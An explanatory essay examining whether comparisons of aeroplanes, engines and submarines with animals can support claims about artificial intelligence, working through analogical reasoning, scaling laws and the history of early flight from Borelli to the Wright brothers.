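# Machines and animals compared: what flight, engines and submarines can and cannot show about artificial intelligence

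## What these analogies claim

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare a machine with an animal, and three comparisons are especially common. Unlike birds, aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A steam engine has no muscles but can haul far more than an elephant. A submarine crosses an ocean using a propeller instead of bending its body like a fish, though it cannot turn or dart as a fish can. Some people conclude from such cases that a machine can think at least as well as a human being without working like a brain. Others draw the opposite conclusion, or deny that the cases are relevant to thinking at all.

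These arguments depend on the difference between a capability and a mechanism. A capability is what a system can do, regardless of how, such as carrying a load a given distance. A mechanism is the physical or computational process by which the system does it. Whether a machine has a given capability depends on how the speaker describes it. Submarines can travel under water from one port to another, but they cannot live as a fish lives. This is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra could liken the question of whether machines can think to the question of whether submarines can swim.

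### Four claims

People use these cases to support four different claims:

1. Possibility: an animal does it, so it is possible.
2. Another mechanism: a machine can do it in a different way.
3. Surpassing: the machine will do it better than the animal.
4. Shared limit: what no animal can do, no machine can do either.

The possibility claim needs the least evidence. A single animal with a capability shows that the capability is physically possible, an inference usually called an existence proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, apply it to the brain in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Brains are made of ordinary matter, and human brains can run a technological civilisation, so ordinary matter can support that level of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares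 note that before anyone understood biochemistry, many people attributed life to a "vital essence" that no one could reproduce. A reader who believes something similar about minds will reject the argument. It holds for everyone else, but it establishes little. A swallow's flight shows that a body of a swallow's weight can fly, but not that a body as heavy as a railway carriage can, or that people can build either one.

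The example of an animal cannot show that a different mechanism would work. Someone has to build the machine, or understand the physics well enough to predict that it would work. In *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against generalising from one example. A person who had seen birds but never aeroplanes, they write, might suppose that every flying thing must flap. The warning is sound, and it gives a reason to doubt that only the biological mechanism works, but it does not show that some other mechanism does. Elsewhere they go further and call the brain "vanishingly unlikely" to be the only way of doing its work. Their evidence is other technologies, including aeroplanes, robot arms and the chess computer Deep Blue. This is an argument by analogy, so anyone who uses it has to show that the rest of what brains do resembles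 those cases in the respect that matters.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret the performance of AI systems, argues that an aeroplane cannot explain how birds fly because it flies by entirely different means. To explain how an animal does something, a machine needs inner workings that correspond to the animal's.

The claim that machines can surpass animals needs a stated measure, with figures for the best animal and the best machine. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of AI, notes that bulldozers are stronger than people and aeroplanes are faster, and proposes that machines can likewise become much more capable at general problem-solving. Its reason is that evolution cannot plan ahead as a designer can. The examples alone are not enough, because a machine can use a different mechanism, and even better parts, and still perform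 worse than an animal. The site's list leaves out such machines, including legged robots, which run with motors instead of muscle. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) compares four-legged robots with 171 species of mammal. The robots' motors already exceed muscle in power density and peak torque (turning force), yet the robots remain significantly slower than animals. Burden (2024), in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, attributes the gap to how the parts work together.

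The shared-limit claim, like the possibility claim, starts from what animals can do, but it treats the best animal's performance as the most that physics allows. That performance shows only that physics allows at least that much. Joseph Le Conte, an American geologist, made this kind of claim in the 1880s from the weight of the largest flying birds. Supporting such a claim requires showing that the limit comes from physics that also applies to the machine, and not from the animal's materials, ancestry or need to feed itself.

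Neurons, the signalling cells of the brain, show how the inference can fail. A neuron needs about a millisecond to reset after it fires, while transistors, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, can switch at 800 gigahertz, about 800 million times as fast. It would therefore be wrong to reason that evolution would have produced faster neurons if any faster device were possible. Unlike a transistor, a neuron has to be a living cell as well as a switch, and it resets by moving millions of potassium ions through its membrane. The example refutes a limit on only one measure of one component, and the comparison with running robots suggests that this may reveal little about the whole system.

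A fair test of any of these claims would cover many capabilities, including obscure ones. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, set out a plan for such a test in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). The plan lists 32 candidate problems, from flying and jumping to liver function and storing energy. For each, the group wanted to find out how long engineers took to reach half of nature's best performance, then to equal it and then to double it. It also wanted to know how much energy or mass the first design to equal nature's used, and how closely the two designs resembled each other. The project page reports no results. Without such a survey, the pattern people see in aeroplanes and steam engines rests on famous cases, and a machine that beats an animal probably becomes famous more easily than one that fails to.

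### How an argument by analogy works

Someone who argues by analogy uses a case that people already understand, the source, to draw a conclusion about another case, the target. Here the source is flight, haulage or swimming, and the target is intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: the source and target share certain known features, the source has a further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. A difference between the two cases that bears on the conclusion is called a disanalogy.

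Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge such an argument, because some are irrelevant. In an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared rules give no reason to infer that congruent line segments do too.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. She set source and target side by side in a table. Each row holds a likeness between the two cases, and each column holds the connections within one case. Her test depends mostly on the columns. In the source, the shared features must have a causal link to the further feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that link. For example, physicists had long modelled the flow of heat on the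 flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. She also required that some of the likenesses be observable without theory.

These conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that metal points, which attract the fluid, would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction. Mathematicians also argue by analogy where there are no causes.

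Paul Bartha, in a book of 2010, kept the core of Hesse's test and loosened the rest. He set two conditions:

- Prior association: in the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion. It may be a cause, a proof or a statistical link.
- Potential for generalisation: there must be some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy.

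Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would list the assumptions used in the proof for rectangles and check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can do this work. In his view, particular facts about the two cases carry each good analogy, and those facts need investigating one case at a time. His objection does little harm to the Hesse and Bartha test if one treats the test as a guide to which facts to look for. Applied to flight and intelligence, it gives a table like this one:

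| | Source: flight | Target: intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Evolution produced animals that fly | Evolution produced animals that think |
| Connection | Air moving past a wing lifts it, whatever drives the wing forward | Open to dispute: does thinking depend only on the computation, whatever carries it out? |
| Conclusion | A machine can fly without flapping | A machine can think without copying the brain |

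The argument depends on the middle row. Engineers can ignore feathers because they know what produces lift, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the details of how planes fly make most facts about birds irrelevant. Someone who extends the argument to intelligence therefore needs a comparable account of what produces intelligence, or evidence from machines that already do intelligent work. Brains differ from wings in many ways, so someone who rejects the argument has to name a specific difference that makes thinking depend on its biological mechanism, even though flight does not depend on feathers.

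Even an analogy that passes the test may show only that a conclusion deserves investigation, not that it is probable. In a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them on subjects they do not yet understand well enough to argue in stronger ways.

The claim that a machine could have a capability through a different mechanism depends on what philosophers call multiple realizability: the thesis that one function, or one kind of mental state, can have many different physical bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the thesis to Hilary Putnam, who observed in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ. He concluded that pain cannot be identical to any single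 physical state. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added in 1972 that many everyday objects are similar. A mousetrap, for example, is anything that catches mice, and people build mousetraps in many ways. Memory probably has many physical bases but water does not, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*. Critics reply that if all examples of memory are similar, they may share some physical property after all. Defenders of the thesis therefore still have to establish it for each capability separately.

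### Three measures

Whether a machine surpasses an animal depends on the measure. Three measures recur wherever people compare things that move.

Cost of transport is the energy a traveller uses, divided by its weight times the distance it covers. It is a number without units, so animals and machines of any size can share one scale, and lower is better. At a steady speed it equals power divided by weight times speed. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, described a two-legged robot from Cornell University with a mass of 13 kilograms, which drew 11 watts while it walked at 0.4 metres per second. Its weight was 13 × 9.8, or about 127 newtons, so its cost of transport was

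11 ÷ (127 × 0.4) ≈ 0.2

A walking human also scores about 0.2. Collins and colleagues estimated a score of 3.2, sixteen times as high, for Honda's Asimo, then among the most advanced humanoid robots.

Efficiency is the useful work a system delivers divided by the energy it consumes. The Cornell robot used 11 watts and turned about 3 of them into mechanical work at the ankles, an efficiency of 27 per cent. The same paper's figures for a walking human imply about 25 per cent. High efficiency does not guarantee a low cost of transport. The estimates for Asimo assume that it turned about half of its electricity into mechanical work, twice the human share. Its cost of transport was still far higher than a human's, because it did about thirty times as much mechanical work for the same weight and distance. Asimo's motors controlled every joint all the time, whereas the Cornell robot has no motor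 at the hip or knee, and its ankle motors never act as brakes. The Cornell robot matches a human in how efficiently it walks but in few other ways, since it can sense only contact with the ground and was built to walk on level floors.

Power-to-weight ratio is the mechanical power that an engine or a muscle delivers per unit of its mass. It matters most to a machine that has to lift its own engine. According to NASA, the Wright brothers wanted 8 to 10 horsepower from an engine of less than 200 pounds, could not buy one, and built their own. *1903 Engine*, a page of specifications, gives the result as 12 horsepower from 81.6 kilograms. One horsepower is about 746 watts, so the ratio was

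12 × 746 ÷ 81.6 ≈ 110 watts per kilogram

The least they had asked for, 8 horsepower from 200 pounds, works out at about 66.

Fifty years before that engine ran, a magazine reader proposed testing any flying machine by its power relative to its weight. In *Flying*, a letter in *Scientific American* of 28 May 1853, the reader called on naturalists to measure the strength that birds put into flight against their weight. The proposed ratio used the weight of the whole flier, whereas the modern ratio often uses only the engine's. The writer declared that a machine with a lower figure than a bird's "must inevitably fail". This is a numerical version of the shared-limit claim. It holds only if a machine needs as much power as a bird does to keep each kilogram in the air, and the writer gave no reason to think so. The editor called the suggestion a good one and proposed also comparing the food that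 sustains the bird with whatever sustains the machine.

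## The argument that no machine could outdo a bird

The magazine reader who wanted to test flying machines against birds in 1853 gave no reason why a bird's figures should be the best possible. Later writers gave reasons, some of them good. The largest birds struggle to take off, a machine carrying a person must weigh several times as much as they do, and weight becomes harder to support as a flier gets larger. In 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb considered the case against flying machines about as complete as a physical demonstration can be, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

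### What doubling a flier does

If a bird doubled in length, breadth and thickness, its weight would become eight times as great (2 × 2 × 2), but its wing area would become only four times as great (2 × 2). This is an example of the square-cube law. When a body grows in proportion, its areas grow as the square of its length and its weight as the cube. A bird of 2 kilograms with 0.2 square metres of wing would become one of 16 kilograms with 0.8 square metres. Its wing loading, the weight carried by each square metre of wing, would rise from 10 kilograms to 20.

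The lift on a wing at a given angle is proportional to its area times the square of its speed. At the smaller bird's speed, the larger bird gets four times the lift for eight times the weight, so it sinks. To stay up, it needs twice as much lift from each square metre of wing, so it has to fly √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. The power it needs is the drag (the resistance of the air) times the speed. The larger bird has the same shape, so its drag is the same fraction of its weight, and it needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, times as much power.

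| Quantity | Grows with length L as | When length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Wing area | L² | × 4 |
| Weight | L³ | × 8 |
| Wing loading | L | × 2 |
| Speed needed to stay up | √L | × 1.41 |
| Power needed to stay up | L³ × √L | × 11.3 |

The power needed to fly level grows with mass M as M^1.167. The physiologist di Prampero (2010) gives the same exponent in *A Brief History of Human Powered Flight*, credits it to the British physiologist Douglas Wilkie, and notes that it also holds for aeroplanes that share one shape. The power that animals can produce grows more slowly, as M^0.79. A bird four times as heavy as another therefore needs about five times the power but has only about three times as much. Above a certain mass, a bird of that shape needs more power than it can produce and cannot fly level. Di Prampero puts this limit at 14 kilograms for a six-hour effort, close to the mass of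 a great bustard, and at 65 kilograms for a ten-minute effort. The first figure is approximate, since the rounded constants in the article give nearly 17.

### Borelli and Mather

The Italian mathematician Borelli, in *On the Movement of Animals* (1680), concluded that people could not fly by their own strength. The muscles that pull a bird's wings down make up at least a sixth of its body weight, while the chest muscles that would have to do this work in a person make up less than a hundredth. Levers would not help, because a lever that multiplies a muscle's force also slows the wing, and a slow wing cannot push a heavy body upwards.

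Borelli also considered making the person lighter with a vessel emptied of air. To lift a man, it would have to hold more than 22,000 cubic feet, and its metal skin would be so thin that the atmosphere would crush it. He was right about that, but the objection does not apply to a vessel full of thin gas, which he mentioned only in passing. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon full of hot air, which pushes outwards on the bag about as hard as the atmosphere pushes inwards.

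The comparison of muscles applies only to people who flap with their arms, not to engines, which inventors had been trying for four decades by 1885. That year, Mather reviewed their designs in *Flying-Machines*, an article in *Popular Science Monthly*, and admitted that the results were "far from encouraging". John Stringfellow's steam-driven model of 1868, for example, weighed only 12 pounds but would not rise from the wire it ran along. Mather nevertheless ended by citing birds as an existence proof, writing that they "completely refute" anyone who says that a successful flying machine is impossible.

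The existence of birds does not settle whether people can build a flying machine. Mather's better arguments come earlier in the article. Mather wrote that nature does not always use the most economical mechanism, and that a ship's propeller is far more efficient than any fish's way of swimming, but gave no measurements for this comparison. Mather also pointed out that steel is stronger than muscle, and predicted that engineers would build machines with more power for their weight than a bird has.

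Mather then tried to calculate how much wing and power a machine would need, starting from a table of wing areas by a French investigator, de Lucy. In the table, a gnat has 48.9 square feet of wing per pound of weight, a sparrow 2.7 and an Australian crane 0.41. Mather found these figures encouraging, because heavy fliers evidently manage with relatively little wing. They do, however, have to fly faster. A 600-pound machine with the crane's proportions would have 246 square feet of wing and need at least 18 horsepower to lift itself straight up. Mather calculated that it could hold its place with only 7.5 horsepower if its wings were at a slight angle to a breeze of 23 miles an hour. That figure is too low, because Mather allowed only half a horsepower for overcoming 56 pounds of drag, which takes about 3.4 horsepower at that speed. The corrected total is about 10 horsepower, but moving forward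 through the air still takes much less power than hovering.

### Le Conte's proof

Joseph Le Conte turned the example of the birds round in 1888. Where Mather saw proof that flight was possible, he saw the heaviest flier that nature had been able to make. Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*, a newspaper reprint of his argument, gives it in three steps:

1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds (23 kilograms) can fly. Natural selection has worked on the problem for ages and has never passed that weight.
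2. An animal is a far more effective flying machine than any that people can hope to build. The limit for machines therefore cannot be higher than 50 pounds.
3. A flying machine with its fuel and its engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.

Le Conte concluded that a machine able to raise, sustain and propel itself is physically impossible.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find a false premise. Suppose someone built a 300-pound machine that flew. If animals are always the more effective fliers, a 300-pound animal could fly too, which contradicts the limit on animals.

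The limit on animals is roughly right for living birds, as Wilkie's scaling argument confirms. Some extinct fliers, including the largest pterosaurs, were probably much heavier, but raising the limit somewhat would not have persuaded Le Conte that a flying machine was possible. His minimum weight for a machine was also reasonable for 1888. Builders have since built lighter machines, but none has weighed close to 50 pounds with a person on board.

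For his remaining claim, that animals are more effective, Le Conte compared birds and machines of the same weight, which is possible only at weights where birds exist, and then applied the result to weights at which no bird flies. But size affects muscle and engines differently. From 10 kilograms to 300, the power a flier needs per kilogram rises by a factor of about 1.8, while the power an animal can produce per kilogram falls by about half. An animal that could only just fly at 10 kilograms would therefore have little more than a quarter of the power it needed at 300. Builders in the 1890s, by contrast, could make engines of several hundred horsepower that weighed less per horsepower than engines of one or two. A machine could therefore fly worse than a bird at 10 kilograms but better than a bird would at 300.

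The claim was doubtful even for machines as light as a bird. Scientific American's nineteenth-century article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced slightly more than one horsepower. With its car and propeller it weighed 16 pounds, less than many wild geese. The engine and boiler produced about 138 watts per kilogram, more than the Wrights' 1903 engine. This comparison favors the steam engine, because the weight excludes water and fuel, and the power was calculated from steam pressure and piston speed.

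Le Conte also argued that a bird has the advantage because its pilot is its brain, which weighs perhaps an ounce, whereas a machine has to carry a 150-pound engineer. The handicap is real, but it shrinks in larger machines because the engineer's weight stays the same. The engineer weighs half as much as a 300-pound machine, but only a fifth as much as a 750-pound one. This is a reason to build larger machines, although the square-cube law suggests building smaller ones.

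Meanwhile Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, was measuring how air supports surfaces that move through it at a slight angle. The formulas in general use could not explain how air holds up a bird. Earlier experiments had explained it better, and Langley's results supported them. Le Conte reconsidered his argument in 1894 in light of this work.

### Newcomb's watchmaker

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, Newcomb argued directly from the square-cube law, without Le Conte's ranking of animals above machines. The larger of two flying machines built to the same design has less wing area for its weight, so Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would succeed first. He predicted that a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Animals seemed to him to confirm the rule, since most fliers are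 insects and the largest, the condor, reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal.

Newcomb argued that a machine would need some new metal or some new force to carry a person. He specified that a sheet of the metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick should weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal could weigh up to about 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. Aluminium, at about 2,700, nearly meets this limit. A flat sheet of aluminium that thin is not as stiff as a board, but a wing can get its stiffness from its structure instead, as a light frame braced with wire and covered in cloth does.

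He also thought muscle was better than any motor then known, because it pulls and pushes flexibly and responds immediately to a brain. These qualities matter for a wing that has to flap and steer at the same time. The motor in a machine with fixed wings and a separate propeller does not need to be so versatile.

In the article, Newcomb mainly wanted to warn optimists, who often answered objections to flying machines by saying "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He replied that this does not follow. Congress had recently paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Newcomb considered this much like trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor by the same method, which nobody would have paid for. The great inventions of the nineteenth century were also not the ones people had long hoped for. Someone asked in 1800 to imagine the future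 would probably have thought of flying machines, not the railway or the telegraph.

The warning is fair, because a record of surprising successes does not show that any particular project will succeed. But Newcomb went further and treated the long history of failed attempts at flight as evidence against it. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had tried to do for thousands of years before they proved it impossible. Unlike that proof, Newcomb's argument depended on which tools and materials were available. Birds also show that flight has at least one solution. The failed attempts are weak evidence about engines, because most of the people who jumped from towers over the centuries had, as Mather noted, no machinery or power.

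### The button and the missing speed

Newcomb returned to the subject in a 1903 essay, after a trial of Langley's full-sized machine had failed. The essay, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, begins by mocking the existence proof, in which an optimist reasons that people must be able to do what a bird does because they are superior to birds in every other way. Newcomb answered that "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", because a flying machine, unlike a bird, has to carry its pilot as dead weight.

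He then illustrated the scaling argument with an inventor who builds a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case. It flies around the room carrying a button. The inventor then doubles every dimension. The new machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so it may carry two or three buttons but never more than four.

Suppose the first machine weighs 1 gram and the button 3, so the wings support 4 grams. After one doubling, the wings support 16 grams and the machine weighs 8, which leaves 8 grams for the load, or fewer than three buttons. After a second doubling, the wings support 64 grams and the machine weighs 64, so it cannot carry a single button.

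The argument assumes that the three machines fly at the same speed. If each one flies 1.41 times as fast as the one before, lift grows eightfold with each doubling, as weight does. The second machine then carries 8 buttons and the third carries 64. But the power needed rises by a factor of 11.3 each time, while the engine's weight rises by a factor of 8. Whether a large machine can fly therefore depends on how much power an engine can deliver for its weight, as well as on geometry.

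Newcomb explained well in the same essay how speed produces lift. A flat surface moving fast enough at a slight slope can bear any weight, and the faster it moves, the smaller the slope it needs. At double the speed, a quarter of the slope gives the same lift. The drag caused by the slope also falls to a quarter, so the power needed to overcome it, which is drag times speed, falls to half. This calculation ignores air friction, as Newcomb noted, and at high enough speeds friction makes the total power needed rise again.

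He rejected speed for another reason, arguing that a machine that depends on it cannot stop. His example was a surface ten feet square, which might have to move at a few hundred feet per second to carry a man, too fast for anyone to land safely. But he had chosen a very small wing. By the wind measurements that Mather used, about 530 square feet of surface at a slope of five degrees would support 600 pounds at 23 miles an hour, or 34 feet per second.

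The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out another way around the law, which was to design the machine like many small ones joined together instead of one large one. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said his law covered only machines of different sizes built on one model. This is a large concession, because an argument about one model cannot show that every model will fail. Yet Newcomb went on to declare in the essay that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted that declaration in its report of a long-distance flight.

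By 1908 Newcomb accepted that flight was practicable and doubted only that it would ever be useful. According to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), a New Zealand newspaper's account of his latest article, he still held that an aeroplane's load depends on the area of its wings, so any important increase would require wings too large to manage. He again left out the possibility of flying faster. He also objected that an aeroplane cannot stop in the air for repairs. This remains a real difference between aeroplanes and ships, but it did not keep aeroplanes out of commerce.

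### What the scaling law still implies

The square-cube law itself is correct. If a designer enlarges an aeroplane without changing its shape, it must fly, take off and land faster, and it needs more power per kilogram. When its length doubles, the cross-section of each strut grows fourfold but the weight on it grows eightfold, so the stress in the material doubles. As Newcomb saw, thinning the parts to save weight also weakens them. A small bird's design therefore cannot simply be enlarged into a large aircraft, which needs stronger materials or a different structure.

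Newcomb pointed out that, under the same law, large size is an advantage for anything that floats. When a steamship doubles in every dimension, its weight, buoyancy and carrying capacity all grow eightfold, while the resistance of the water at a given speed grows only fourfold. Larger ships therefore need less power per ton of cargo, and shipbuilders had been making ocean steamers larger for that reason. Newcomb recommended giant airships for the same reason.

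A designer can also give up the proportions of a bird, as builders did to achieve human-powered flight, which Borelli had thought impossible. In the 1970s a team led by the American engineer Paul MacCready built the Gossamer Condor, an aircraft whose pilot pedalled to turn a propeller, using the leg muscles instead of flapping wings with the chest muscles. Di Prampero gives its mass as 32 kilograms and its wing area as 97.2 square metres, so with a 65-kilogram pilot each square metre of wing carries about 1 kilogram. That is about 4.9 square feet of wing per pound, far more than a sparrow has and close to de Lucy's figure of 5.1 for the cockchafer, a large beetle. A similar aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, crossed the English Channel in 1979. Such a large wing supports its load at very low speed, so the pilot's legs can supply enough power, but the Condor flies at only about 12 kilometres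 an hour and would make no progress against a wind of that speed.

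## What the aeroplane took from birds

Most aeroplanes, like the Gossamer Condor, do not flap, but early inventors still learned from birds. The man who first separated the wing from the means of propulsion worked from a gliding bird, and the Wright brothers balanced their machines by twisting the wings, as Wilbur Wright believed buzzards did. People often say that flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds, and the artificial-intelligence researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford have used this claim to argue against machines that imitate people. The claim is true of flapping, but not of these other features.

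### One wing with two jobs

A bird flying level at a steady speed needs an upward force equal to its weight and a forward force equal to its drag, and its wings supply both. Air pushes on a wing roughly at right angles to the airflow. On the downstroke, the air meets the wings from ahead and below, so the force tilts forward. Most of it holds the bird up and the rest pulls it along. The outer wing does most of the pulling because it moves up and down much farther than the part near the body. Cayley, an English baronet who studied flight for half a century, estimated in 1810 that about a third of a bird's wing propels it. The rest gives support on both the upstroke and the downstroke.

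Cayley also used a calculation to explain why a wing propels better than an oar. If a flier is moving at 35 feet per second, an oar has to sweep backwards at that speed just to keep up with the passing air, and at 42.5 feet per second to get a tenth of a pound of push from each square foot. A wing that beats downwards at a slant gets the same push from a stroke of just over 4 feet per second.

Inventors before Cayley wanted one mechanism to provide both lift and thrust, as a bird's wing does, so they built flapping machines. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley*, in 1799 he engraved a silver disc with a design that had a fixed wing for lift, a tail for control and separate flappers for thrust.

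He explained the reasoning ten years later. Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), began with large birds that hold their wings still and skim along a level path. He split the force of the air on such a wing into an upward part, equal to the bird's weight, and a backward part, which gradually slows the bird. If something else supplied a forward force equal to the backward part, the wing could stay still and the flight could go on. His example was a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, with 200 square feet of wing at an angle of 6 degrees to the path, moving at 35 feet per second:

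backward force = 200 × tan 6° ≈ 21 pounds

Cayley used the rook to decide how much weight a square foot of curved wing could carry. The rook has about one square foot of wing per pound and flies at about 34.5 feet per second. At that speed, a pull of 21 pounds, from a cord or any other source, would keep the machine in the air. This takes about 1.3 horsepower, although Cayley left the resistance of the body out of the calculation.

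Cayley had two reasons to doubt that large wings could flap. A small bird's upstroke is so short that the bird hardly sinks before the next beat, but a large wing takes longer to return, and the machine would fall farther than the next stroke could lift it. The air also presses on a long wing far from its hinge, so the engine would have to overcome a great deal of leverage. A fixed wing avoids both problems, but Cayley had no engine light enough to drive a propeller, and he went back to flapping wings several times. He published his 1809 essay because he had read reports that a Viennese watchmaker called Degen had raised himself into the air on artificial wings. The reports did not mention that a balloon carried most of Degen's weight.

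### Lift and drag in numbers

The modern equation for lift is

L = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

where L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, V the speed through the air, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, a number without units that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so anyone who knows the weight, speed and area can work out the coefficient a flier needs.

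In *How We Made the First Flight*, Orville Wright recalled that the brothers let the weight of their 1903 machine, pilot included, rise to 750 or 800 pounds. The lower figure is 340 kilograms, a weight of about 3,330 newtons. The Flyer had 47.4 square metres of wing and moved through the air at about 13.7 metres per second on its first flight. Taking the density of air as 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre,

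C = 3,330 ÷ (½ × 1.225 × 13.7² × 47.4) ≈ 0.61

The Flyer needed a lift coefficient of about 0.6. At half the speed it would have needed about 2.4, far more than a plain wing can reach. The same equation, which has no term for feathers or flapping, gives about 0.7 for a rook, using Cayley's figures. After adjusting for speed, the rook and a machine several hundred times as heavy therefore need nearly the same lift from each square metre of wing.

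Lift costs drag, and the lift-to-drag ratio measures how much. It is the upward force on a flier divided by the air resistance it must overcome. In a steady glide through still air it also gives the distance covered for each unit of height lost, so a glider with a ratio of 6 travels about six feet forward for every foot it sinks. Wilbur Wright reported the figures for the brothers' second glider in a speech to engineers in Chicago. Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, put its total resistance at 40 pounds when it carried its pilot at 24 miles an hour. Glider and pilot weighed 240 pounds, so the ratio was 6. To fly level, the same machine would have needed

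40 pounds × 35.2 feet per second ≈ 1,410 foot-pounds per second

or about 2.6 horsepower (Wilbur gave the rounder figure of 2⅓), before adding the weight of an engine. Doubling the ratio would halve the power. This is why the Wrights cared more about the ratio than about lift alone, which a designer can always increase with a bigger wing.

### From storks to a wind tunnel

On a flat plate, the air's force acts at right angles to the surface, which limits the ratio of lift to drag to about 9.5 when the plate is at 6 degrees to the airflow, and to less at steeper angles. Birds' wings are curved. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had been fascinated by storks since boyhood, measured the forces on curved surfaces and found that they gave more lift and less drag than flat ones. They can do this because the force on a curved wing can lean forward of the right angle.

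The Wrights checked this at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, by flying their empty glider like a kite and measuring its pull. At an angle of 13 degrees, it supported 108 pounds. If the force had acted at right angles to the wing, the wing alone would have pulled back with nearly 25 pounds of force. They measured 23 pounds for the whole machine, including its frame and wires.

Lilienthal's numbers served the Wrights less well than his idea. Designers of the time used an older form of the lift equation, with the wind in miles an hour, the area in square feet and the lift in pounds. In place of the air's density it had a constant, 0.005, credited to the engineer John Smeaton. Lilienthal's table gave a coefficient of 0.545 for a wing at 3 degrees. For the 308 square feet of the 1901 glider in a wind of 17 miles an hour, this comes to

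0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

which is just enough for the glider and its pilot. In practice that wind would not hold up even the glider, which weighed 100 pounds by itself. Wilbur concluded that their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, that Smeaton's constant was at least 20 per cent too large, and that Lilienthal's coefficient was almost half as large again as the brothers' own measurements suggested. With those corrections the sum becomes

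0.004 × 14.8² × 308 × 0.36 ≈ 97 pounds

Wilbur also thought that two wings, one above the other, lift somewhat less than a single wing of the same total area, which would explain more of the shortfall. Cayley's experiments of 1809 imply a constant of about 0.0039, and the Wrights could have avoided part of the problem by using it.

The brothers then built a wind tunnel. *The Wright Brothers*, an older history, reports that they ran thousands of tests on small models of curved wings. Their early results supported Lilienthal's view that curved wings worked better than flat ones, but their values differed markedly from his, especially at angles below 10 degrees. They designed their 1902 glider from their own tables, and its flights persuaded them that they could calculate a machine's performance before building it.

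Measurement also changed the wing's shape. Birds had suggested a curve, but observing them could not show how deep a glider's curve should be. The Wrights had given the 1901 wing a curve as deep as one-twelfth of its width from front to back, to match Lilienthal's, and the glider tended to dive. To find out why, they took off the upper wing and flew it alone as a kite. In a strong wind and at a small angle, it pulled downwards. The air was striking the front of the deep curve from above, so the centre of lift had moved towards the rear and was tipping the nose down. They flattened the ribs with wires, and the glider responded to its controls again.

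The propeller owed less to birds, at least in appearance. The Wrights hoped to adapt the theory of ships' propellers, but the books in the Dayton library contained only rules of thumb that did not carry over to air. They decided that a propeller was "simply an aeroplane travelling in a spiral course", or a rotating wing, and spent months calculating its thrust from what they knew about wings. A propeller blade and the outer part of a bird's wing both produce thrust by cutting across the oncoming air at an angle, but the blade has no upstroke and never has to stop and reverse.

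### The buzzard and the magician

By 1900 the Wrights thought that others had more or less solved the problems of wings and engines, and that the remaining problem was balance. Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by swinging his body. He spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and died after a crash in 1896.

*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1900) describes another method of keeping balance. Chanute was a Chicago engineer who had written the standard history of attempts at flight. Wright was sure that birds had "more positive and energetic methods of regaining equilibrium" than shifting their weight. When a gust tips a buzzard over, he wrote, the bird twists the rear of one wing tip up and the other down. The wings then meet the air at different angles, so one lifts more than the other and the bird rolls level like "an animated windmill". He planned to use the same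 "torsion principle" in a glider.

*The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) reports that Orville Wright could later think of nothing original the brothers had learned from birds. Learning to fly from birds, he said, was "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician". Only someone who already knows the trick can see how the magician does it.

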